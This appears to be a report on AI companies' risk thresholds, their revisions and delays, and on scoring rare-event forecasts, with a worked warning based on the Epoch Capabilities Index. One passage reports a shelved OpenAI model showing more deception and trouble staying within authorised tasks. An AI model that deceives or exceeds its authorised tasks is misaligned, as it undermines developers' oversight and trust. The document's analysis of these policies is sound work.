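But judgement is harder for outsiders to check and can be hard for the company too. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the company's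 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Companies could keep their tests unchanged for six months at a time. Before training a new model, a company would publish the tests and the results that would count as crossing the threshold, then choose harder tests for the following model. Staff would still use judgement to choose the tests, but before they knew how the model performed.

### AI that speeds up AI research

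Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise than its biological one. A model meets it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier pace is the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

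Anthropic gives an example of doubling the pace. Suppose that in a normal year companies triple the computing power they use to train a model, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, two such years fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

Researchers' productivity has to rise much more than twofold to achieve this. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold, or three normal years of improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Tripling the pace of this progress would then take 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and about ten after allowing for good ideas getting harder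 to find. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI was making them about 12 times as productive, although such self-reports are unreliable.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two other thresholds, developed from a workshop with 20 participants.

| | Threshold One: automation | Threshold Two: rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Giving up AI agents would cost a company more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers | AI agents can quickly improve AI to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions |
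| Limits | Covers only research and engineering done in software | For example within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power used to train leading models and help from only a handful of people |
| Safeguards needed by then | Staff understand how the company trains and tests its AI, and can detect agents that misuse computing power | The company quickly tells its government about new catastrophic risks and can prevent theft of its software |

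If AI multiplies every employee's output by the same factor, a company reaches Threshold One when AI doubles productivity, because losing the AI would then reduce output as much as losing half the staff. It would therefore reach Threshold One long before Anthropic's threshold, which requires roughly a tenfold gain in labour. A company could test for Threshold One without laying anyone off by having randomly chosen teams work without AI for a month.

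Threshold Two has more numbers but is much harder to test. Testing it directly would mean letting AI agents improve themselves until they could cause a catastrophe, so a company would have to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Clymer and colleagues add that companies might never cross this threshold if software improvements alone can't produce such rapid gains.

Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for either threshold before starting would be two years late. To be ready in time, it would have to start when it forecast that the threshold was about two years away, so even a rule about present abilities depends on a forecast.

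### Different answers in one week

In November 2026, people applied Anthropic's threshold for automated research to nearly the same evidence and reached different answers.

| Date | Who | Had AI research crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards no |
| 6 November | Cotra | Yes |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, but "this assessment is uncertain" |
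| 10 November | Anthropic, on its research as a whole | Yes, judging by what it expects from future models |

After studying Anthropic's private data, METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, while a factor of two means an 81-fold gain. The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimate for the year to October, which ranges from 1.3 to 3.

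Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Readers can't easily choose between these judgements, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed it because it thought the information could help other AI developers move faster.

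Anthropic's last two answers are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. The later answer appeared in an amended share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic based that answer on expectations because benchmark trends show faster research only after it has happened, and the company admitted it had missed an acceleration this way before.

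Basing the threshold on expectations makes the warning earlier but turns the threshold into a forecast. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic expects to speed up progress, by how much, or when. A scorable version might give an 80% chance that progress on a named index in 2027 will be at least twice as fast as the old pace.

### "We cannot rule it out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. These include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not found that the model had crossed it.

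This precaution followed the company's rules. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If it could not make that case, it had to apply the safeguards, even if it had not shown that the model had reached the threshold.

Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The forecasters who had given a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons were therefore scored on a decision the company made under uncertainty, and the result did not show that AI could give such help.

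"We cannot rule it out" is almost impossible to prove wrong. It describes the company's evidence at the time, so later proof that the model was harmless would not contradict it. The statement would be false only if the company already had good enough evidence to rule the danger out. Like "fair chance", it also covers very different levels of risk, perhaps anything from 2% to 60%.

If the company added a probability to its judgement, researchers could score it against later evidence. Companies can store their models, so researchers could test Claude Opus 4 again years later with methods that did not exist in 2025. The best evidence would probably be a randomised trial of the harmless task, in which some amateurs use the model without its filters and others use only older tools. If the company had given a 30% chance that the model would pass, its Brier score would be 0.49 after a pass and 0.09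 after a failure. The number of real attacks would be poor evidence, because the safeguards may have prevented some.

Even without probabilities, a long series of such precautions would show how often models turn out to have the ability when a company says it "cannot rule it out." If a company said this about ten models and later trials found the ability in two, the phrase would have meant about 20%, and readers could use that figure to interpret it the next time.

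In August 2026, according to the trading site Webull, Anthropic said it was still acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping with chemical or biological weapons. The rud.is blog reports that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. Triggering the safeguards early had not guaranteed that they would work, and outsiders learned of the gap only because the company reported it.

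OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework, after rating earlier models one level lower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to critical capabilities. A threshold without a specified response can raise an alarm, but nobody can check whether the company responded as it had promised.

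### Clarifications and relaxations

Companies describe many changes to their policies as clarifications. A change is a clarification if every case that the old wording settled has the same outcome under the new wording. If the company now has to do less in any of those cases, the change is a relaxation, even if there is a good reason for it.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
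| October 2024 | Anthropic | An AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing and preparation, without automatically requiring stronger safeguards | Relaxed |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The usual interval between full tests grows from three months to six | Relaxed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | The threshold for AI research becomes two, and a new one covers weapons programmes run by states | Clarified and extended |
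| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a tracked danger, and limits on release can loosen if a rival releases a similar model | Relaxed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Relaxed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Most promises to hold models back become recommendations for the whole industry | Relaxed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Ambiguity resolved in favour of the higher threshold |
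| July 2026 | Anthropic | Automation that only offsets a slowdown in progress does not count | Narrowed |

Anthropic gave reasons for its changes and keeps old versions on its website, so outsiders can sort them this way. Some of the reasons are good. For example, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests and explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. As with the Sahm rule, a change made after a failure is fair only if the failure stays on the record, and Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline.

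The timing of other changes is more suspicious. About a week before Anthropic first applied its security standard to a model, it dropped the requirement that the standard protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That may be right, but the company lowered the requirement just when meeting it would have become expensive.

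The April 2026 change, though called a clarification, also mattered because if "doubling" had meant researchers' productivity, the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported that month might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it had always meant the pace of progress, and its original phrase about compressing two years of progress into one supports this.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework made its limits depend on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but that the new version could allow it to release even a "critical" one if a rival had already done so. If every company adopted such a rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the framework's definition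 of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old critical threshold had described AI that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests.

The largest relaxation came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new policy requires a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. If rivals are close behind and lack strong safeguards, the policy does not require Anthropic to wait.

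Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises. The new policy may describe Anthropic's future conduct more accurately, but the old one failed as a commitment because the company withdrew it before it became hard to keep.

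### What a company gains or loses from a trigger

A company that declares a threshold crossed may have to delay a product, spend more on security and undergo outside review. For example, if a risk report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated research and omits important information, Anthropic must get the report reviewed externally. Its chief executive, who helps decide whether a model has crossed that threshold, is also responsible for the company's revenue. A false alarm harms an AI company immediately, whereas an official who sets terrorism alerts mainly fears failing to warn of a real attack.

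Declaring a threshold crossed can also help a company, because it implies that the company's AI is powerful and its managers are careful. Both messages may appeal to investors, and Anthropic's declaration appeared in a prospectus. However, a company selling shares must legally disclose risks, so the prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to impress investors.

Careful conduct also attracts staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested in it. This gives companies a stronger commercial reason to take visible precautions than ones nobody can see.

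In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi expects companies to follow their judgement when it conflicts with the written rule. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or ignore the result. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, a threshold would reveal little about what a company will do, although it could still make the company collect evidence and explain its decision.

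### The delays of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are faults in behaviour, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

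The company therefore does not appear to have shelved the model under a published capability threshold. A threshold may have mattered indirectly, because a highly capable model needs adequate safeguards and deception could make them inadequate. But the reported reason was that the model failed to meet company standards, and outsiders can't predict from that which result would lead the company to shelve the next one.

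On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Twenty days earlier, the company had said that it had met its threshold for automated research. But under the policy, meeting that threshold leads to security research, closer monitoring of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and published reports. The policy requires a delay only in the two situations involving competitors, and Amodei did not attribute the steps to either. He called them voluntary first steps towards laws he would like to see, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

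The threshold may still have influenced the decision, since both the declaration and the delay reflect concern about AI speeding up its own development. But no one could have predicted a six-week delay just from reading the policy and knowing that Anthropic had met the threshold. The delay may also have had little effect on the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

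## Scoring a rare, one-time event, with an AI warning worked through

None of the AI companies' thresholds comes with a probability, so nobody can score them. If a company did give a probability for a disaster that has never happened, readers would still need a long time to judge whether it was accurate. Most years would pass without the disaster, which is what both calm and worried forecasters expect.

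### What quiet years can show

Suppose Ines gives an AI disaster a 1% chance each year and Omar gives it 5%. A year without a disaster is 99% likely if Ines is right and 95% likely if Omar is, so it favours Ines's estimate by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042. Each further year without a disaster multiplies the evidence by the same factor. The evidence reaches 20 to 1, which most people would call strong, after 73 such years.

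| Lower yearly forecast | Higher yearly forecast | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 15 |
| 1% | 10% | 32 |
| 1% | 5% | 73 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 332 |

Dividing 3 by the gap between the two forecasts gives a good estimate (3 ÷ 0.04 = 75 for Ines and Omar). The gap in percentage points therefore matters more than the ratio between the forecasts. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold and could lead to very different policies, but three centuries of peace would barely be enough to tell them apart.

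One disaster would also cancel 39 quiet years of evidence against Omar, because a disaster is five times as likely under his forecast as under Ines's. Even if Ines is right, she may not get her 73 quiet years, because at 1% a year a disaster is slightly more likely than not within that time.

A cleverer score would not speed this up. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) draws on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. The lemma shows that, for a given rate of false positives, no test detects the truth more often than one based on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is the ratio used here.

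More questions would help. Twenty independent dangers, each with forecasts of 1% and 5%, could supply the same evidence in under four years. But AI dangers are mostly not independent, because one surprise about the pace of progress would affect nearly all of them.

### Small probabilities under the two scores

The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but they treat small probabilities very differently.

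| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.61 |

If the disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in 10,000 does only 0.02 worse on the Brier score than one who gave it one chance in 100, about the same as the gap between forecasts of 48% and 50%. Under the log score the gap is 4.6, because the log score depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding up log scores over the years is equivalent to multiplying the yearly factors for Ines and Omar.

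The log score is therefore the better choice when the argument is about whether a risk is tiny or merely small. However, a single forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, which outweighs decades of good forecasts. Organisers can limit the worst possible score to about 11.5 by setting a floor of, for example, 0.001% in advance and treating any lower forecast as that figure.

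### Judging forecasters only after disasters

In 2012 an Italian court found six scientists and a government official guilty of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers credited superior foresight to the economists who had predicted it. In both cases people examined the forecasts because something terrible had happened, and they had no such reason to examine the same forecasters' records in ordinary years.

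Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. The paper demonstrates this by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, and comparing three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, another always forecasts the long-run average, and an "extremist" knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better.

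| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the extreme cases. When an outcome is very large, chance has usually pushed it up, so an honest forecast is too low and the extremist's exaggerated one is closer. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because chance then plays little part in the extremes. It is therefore worst in fields where outcomes are hard to predict, such as seismology and economics, and probably AI forecasting too.

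Real forecasts show the same pattern. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, the model that was best overall fell behind a simpler one. All four models also seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

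The incentive is even cruder for a yes-or-no event. Suppose one disaster happens in a century. In the year of the disaster, an alarmist who says 90% every year has a log score of 0.11, where lower is better, while an honest forecaster who says 1% has 4.61. Over the whole century, the alarmist averages 2.28 and the honest forecaster 0.06. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that the alarmist loses nothing as long as no disaster comes, because nobody evaluates the forecast, and gains a great deal if one does. Lerch and colleagues trace the problem back to 1713, when the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wrote that a lucky hit on an unlikely event can earn praise for a very silly forecast.

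Evaluators may still select cases by what the forecaster said. They can take every occasion when a forecaster gave a disaster at least a 20% chance and count how often the disaster happened. Finley's tornado record passes this test, since tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings. Selecting by outcome would mean looking only at the 51 occasions with tornadoes. He warned of 28 of those, but he could have warned of all 51 by issuing a warning every day.

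### Weighting thresholds

Evaluators who care most about disasters might try scoring every year but counting disaster years ten times as much. This also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1% would get the best expected score by announcing

10 × 0.01 ÷ (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 9%.

The result is the same for the Brier and log scores. Any weight that depends on the outcome makes a proper score improper, because the forecaster can anticipate the weight and shift the forecast towards the outcome that counts more.

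Threshold-weighted scores attach the weight to levels of harm chosen in advance. They need a forecast of an amount, such as next year's losses from AI-driven cyberattacks, and they apply the Brier score to the question "Will losses exceed this level?" at each level that matters. In the notation of Lerch and colleagues, the score is

∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the stated chance that losses are at most *z*, *y* is the actual loss, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the loss was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*(*z*) is large for disastrous levels and can be zero for the rest.

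Suppose the evaluators care about only two levels of loss, $10 billion and $100 billion, and weight them equally. A calm forecaster gives losses a 5% chance of exceeding $10 billion and a 1% chance of exceeding $100 billion. An alarmed forecaster gives 20% and 10% for the same two levels.

| Actual losses | Calm forecaster | Alarmed forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.003 | 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.05 |
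| $20 billion | 0.95² + 0.01² = 0.90 | 0.80² + 0.10² = 0.65 |

The year with $2 billion in losses still counts, and it worsens the alarmed forecaster's score. When Lerch and colleagues used a score of this kind in their simulation, with all its weight on extreme levels, the perfect forecaster returned to first place (0.018) and the extremist came last (0.575).

But weighted scoring only removes the reward for constant alarm. It doesn't make the evidence arrive sooner, and Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores are generally no better than unweighted ones at separating good forecasts from bad. When no outcome has yet passed the threshold, the weighted score favours whoever gave the extreme region the least probability. An evaluator who applied it to AI catastrophes today would reward the forecaster who gave them the lowest probability, whatever the true risk. For a single yes-or-no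 event, there is only one threshold, so the weighted score is the same as the Brier score.

### Scoring a date before the event happens

Many AI forecasts give a date, such as 2040, and critics rarely want to wait that long to judge them. Critics can instead score only the part of the forecast that covers the time already passed. Suppose two people forecast when AI will first be able to run a company without human help.

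| Chance that it happens by the end of | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 5% |
| 2028 | 45% | 12% |
| 2029 | 65% | 20% |
| 2030 | 80% | 30% |

If AI has not reached the milestone by the end of 2028, the log score uses the probability each forecast gave to the milestone coming after 2028. That was 55% for the early forecast and 88% for the late one, so the scores are 0.60 and 0.13, and the evidence favours the late forecast by 1.6 to 1. If AI then reaches the milestone in 2029, the score uses the probability each forecast gave to that year, which was 20% for the early forecast and 8% for the late one. The final scores are 1.61 and 2.53, and the evidence now favours the early forecast by 2.5 to 1. The final score replaces the interim one because the probabilities for 2029 already include the chance that the milestone does not arrive earlier.

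The Brier version adds up the squared errors at every year-end so far. At the end of 2028, the total is 0.20² + 0.45² = 0.24 for the early forecast and 0.05² + 0.12² = 0.02 for the late one.

Both versions put the weight on dates that have passed, just as a threshold-weighted score puts more weight on chosen levels of harm. The evaluators have to set the interim dates in advance. Otherwise, a critic can publish the score when it looks worst for the forecaster. Neither version can distinguish two forecasts that agree up to 2028 and differ only afterwards, even if one gives a 50% chance that the event will never happen.

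This method can compare the August 2026 forecasts of AI 2027's two main authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 10% chance that AI able to replace a company's programmers will not have arrived by the end of April 2030, while Lifland's gives a little under 50%. If it has not arrived by then, the evidence will favour Lifland's forecast by nearly five to one. Because the forecasts are so far apart, one missed deadline can outweigh decades of quiet years.

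### Testing revisions

A forecaster who changes a predicted date may be responding to evidence or to the current mood. Outsiders can partly tell which, even without knowing what the right probability was.

An honest probability should not drift in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who expects to raise it later should raise it now. The size of the changes matters as well. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that an honest forecaster's probabilities must, on average, move exactly as much as uncertainty falls. They define the two quantities as follows:

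- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Going from 20% to 50% and back again gives 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.
- **Uncertainty** is *p*(1 − *p*). It is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero when the answer is known.

Once an event has resolved, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the whole series equals the uncertainty at the start.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each of the four years before a deadline. The chance that it happens by the deadline is 34.4% at the start (1 − 0.9⁴), 27.1% after one quiet year, 19% after two, 10% after three and zero after four.

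| Result | Chance of this result | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in year 1 | 10% | 34 → 100 | 0.43 |
| Event in year 2 | 9% | 34 → 27 → 100 | 0.54 |
| Event in year 3 | 8.1% | 34 → 27 → 19 → 100 | 0.67 |
| Event in year 4 | 7.3% | 34 → 27 → 19 → 10 → 100 | 0.83 |
| No event | 65.6% | 34 → 27 → 19 → 10 → 0 | 0.03 |

The average movement, weighting each result by its chance, is 0.226. The uncertainty at the start, 0.344 × 0.656, is also 0.226.

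In the most likely case, the forecaster lowers the forecast four times in a row. An honest forecaster has to do this, though a hostile reader could call it a long retreat. Each fall balances the chance of a sudden jump to 100%. In the first year, for example, 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 27.1% = 34.4%, which is the starting forecast. A single series that drifts one way therefore proves nothing, and the drift test needs many forecasts, some of which end with the event.

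Now suppose the forecaster instead goes from 34% to 60%, 30%, 65% and finally zero. The movement is 0.70, about three times the starting uncertainty. An honest forecaster could move that much up to about a third of the time, even though it looks erratic. Rejecting honesty with 95% confidence from one such series requires movement of about 2.6, according to the best formula Augenblick and Rabin give for any starting probability. A single series can't fail the test by moving too little, because some honest forecasters hardly move at all before they turn out to be right.

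The test becomes useful when someone pools many series. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each series, then checking whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others, so overreaction seems to be a stable habit.

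Random error in reported probabilities can look like overreaction. If each reported probability has a random error of about five percentage points, every revision adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement on average, so a hundred revisions add 0.5. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to the beliefs of AI agents and corrects for errors in measuring those beliefs.

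The tests can't show from AI 2027's median forecasts whether the revisions were reasonable. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a forecaster publishes only an expected value, any series of changes is compatible with honest updating, because the forecaster may have had a very wide range of outcomes in mind. Medians also leave out how wide that range was, and they move later as time passes without the event. If the event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the median date is always about six and a half years away.

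The authors would have to report the probability for one fixed deadline each time. A rough version of this test is possible for Kokotajlo's forecasts. In January 2026 he gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace programmers would arrive by late 2029, and by August the figure for the same deadline was a little under 90%. Treated as a single update, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both about 0.14. The two are always equal for a single update from 50%, so the match is not evidence of good updating. The authors also changed their target in August, when they began to assume that nobody would slow AI down. A useful test would need perhaps a dozen questions with fixed deadlines and wording, and forecasts updated every quarter.

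### Warnings that prevent their own event

A forecast can also change the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if nobody warns of it, and governments take precautions that lower that chance by five percentage points for every ten in the published forecast. If a forecaster announces 20%, the precautions lower the chance to 10%, so the forecast is now too high. Only a forecast of 13.3% stays accurate after publication, because it leads to precautions that lower the chance from 20% to 13.3%.

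With these numbers, a forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should announce 22.5% rather than 13.3%. Doing so lowers the true chance of the disaster to 8.75% and gives an expected score of 0.099, compared with 0.116 for 13.3%. Exaggerating improves the expected score because it makes the disaster less likely, and forecasters score well when unlikely events don't happen. The proof that proper scores reward honesty doesn't apply here because it assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

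The usual remedy is a pair of conditional forecasts, such as "20% if governments do nothing and 8% if they pass new rules". If governments pass the rules, only the 8% is scored, so the rules no longer make the forecaster look wrong. But nobody will learn whether the 20%, which was the warning, was right. The forecaster also has little reason to think hard about a forecast whose condition is unlikely. If the condition has a 2% chance of holding, a mistake that would worsen the Brier score by 0.1 worsens the expected score by only 0.002.

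Readers can easily mistake such a pair for a measure of whether the rules work. Governments tend to act when the danger is serious, which can make the rules look harmful. Suppose the danger has a 30% chance of being serious and is otherwise slight, and that action halves the risk in either case.

| | Serious danger | Slight danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments act | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster if they act | 20% | 1% |
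| Chance of disaster if they don't | 40% | 2% |

A well-calibrated forecaster would give a disaster a 16% chance if governments act and a 5% chance if they don't, because action is mostly a sign that the danger is serious. Both forecasts could score well, but a minister who read them as advice would wrongly decide not to act.

A better way to estimate what a precaution achieves is to compare incidents at companies that adopt it with incidents at companies that don't, preferably with companies assigned to the two groups at random. This works for stolen models or dangerous answers to users, of which there may be dozens, but not for a transition that could happen only once. For such an event, the issuer can at least publish an unconditional forecast beside the conditional ones.

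### A warning written in full

The following warning is an illustration with invented probabilities. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, because the index is public and covers several years.

*There is a 20% chance that the best AI model released to the public during 2027 will score at least 30 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best one released by the end of 2026.*

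Thirty points a year is twice the 15 that the AI Futures Project reported in August 2026. Epoch AI's own estimate, from data of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Its trend line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027, so a crossing would probably mean a score of around 200.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Warning window | 1 January to 31 December 2027, by date of public release |
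| Who counts as the public | Any paying customer, so private previews and internal models don't count |
| Index version | Epoch's public code as of 31 December 2026, run on every benchmark result that Epoch has published by 31 March 2028 |
| Resolution criterion | Yes if the central estimates for the two models, taken from the same run, differ by at least 30.0 points; otherwise no |
| Resolver | Three statisticians with no stake in an AI company, named before the window opens, who decide by 30 April 2028 |
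| Fallback | If Epoch stops publishing, the resolvers run the same code on results from developers and independent leaderboards |
| Reference forecast | 5% |
| Expiry | The warning lapses on 31 December 2027, and any renewal is a new warning with its own score |
| Revision rule | The issuer may change the probability but no other term, dates each change and keeps the old figures public |

The index version needs this much care because Epoch's scores change. Epoch AI says it estimates them all together, so new results can shift a model's score even when that model's own results have not changed. Epoch once scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and later at 153.06. Subtracting an old score from a new one could therefore add or remove about a point of progress, so both scores have to come from one run. Epoch has also left open the possibility of changing the two models that fix its scale. The frozen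 code keeps them 20 points apart, so 30 points always means one and a half times the distance between them.

The warning freezes the code but allows new benchmarks, because benchmarks measure progress poorly once models score close to 100%, and a frozen set might be too easy to register a 30-point rise. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks before it gets a score, so the extra three months give Epoch time to test models released in December 2027. The scores are still imprecise. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 in September, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8. The resolvers use the central estimates anyway, because both sides could dispute a rule about overlapping ranges.

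Epoch publishes the figures, but someone else resolves the warning. According to Epoch AI, the paper behind the index's method was funded by Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks. This is no reason to distrust the scores, since Epoch keeps full rights over the index, but using a separate resolver is an easy precaution.

The revision rule also needs a way to score changes. Each day's Brier score has a weight of 1/365, and days after the crossing model's release score zero. If the issuer says 20% for 300 days and 40% for the last 65, and no model crosses, the total score is 0.04 × 300/365 + 0.16 × 65/365, or 0.061. The divisor stays at 365 even if a model crosses in March. Dividing by the number of days until the crossing would give each day more weight when the crossing came early, and weights that depend on the outcome reward exaggeration.

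### How likely is a 30-point rise?

The record is short. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 but cautions against relying on the scores from before 2023. The best public score rose by about 4 points in the year to September 2024, by 20 in the following year and by 12 in the year after that. It has not risen by more than 20 points in any 12-month period since the start of 2023.

The base rate is thus zero in three full years, but zero can't serve as the reference forecast because a single crossing would give it an infinite log score. A common correction adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1 in 5, or 20%. That is probably too high, because it ignores how far short of 30 points each year fell. The warning uses 5% as its reference forecast, a judgement that critics can dispute only before the window opens.

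The figure should arguably be higher, because the index's growth rate has nearly doubled once already, from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, around the time of the first models trained to reason at length. Another doubling would produce a crossing if it came early enough in the window. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier pace also supports a higher figure, if that pace carries over to public models. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models supports a lower figure. If other companies follow, the public index could stay flat while models inside the companies improve quickly, and the resolvers would record a false alarm.

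That pause also means the warning could prevent the event it forecasts. The issuer could add a forecast that assumes no such pauses, but the score is based on the 20%, which applies whether or not there is a pause.

### Scores for 20% and 5%

The table shows how the warning and the reference forecast would score if neither changed during the year.

| | 20% forecast | 5% forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
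| Crossing: Brier score | 0.64 | 0.90 | |
| Crossing: log score | 1.61 | 3.00 | 4 to 1 for the 20% forecast |
| No crossing: Brier score | 0.04 | 0.0025 | |
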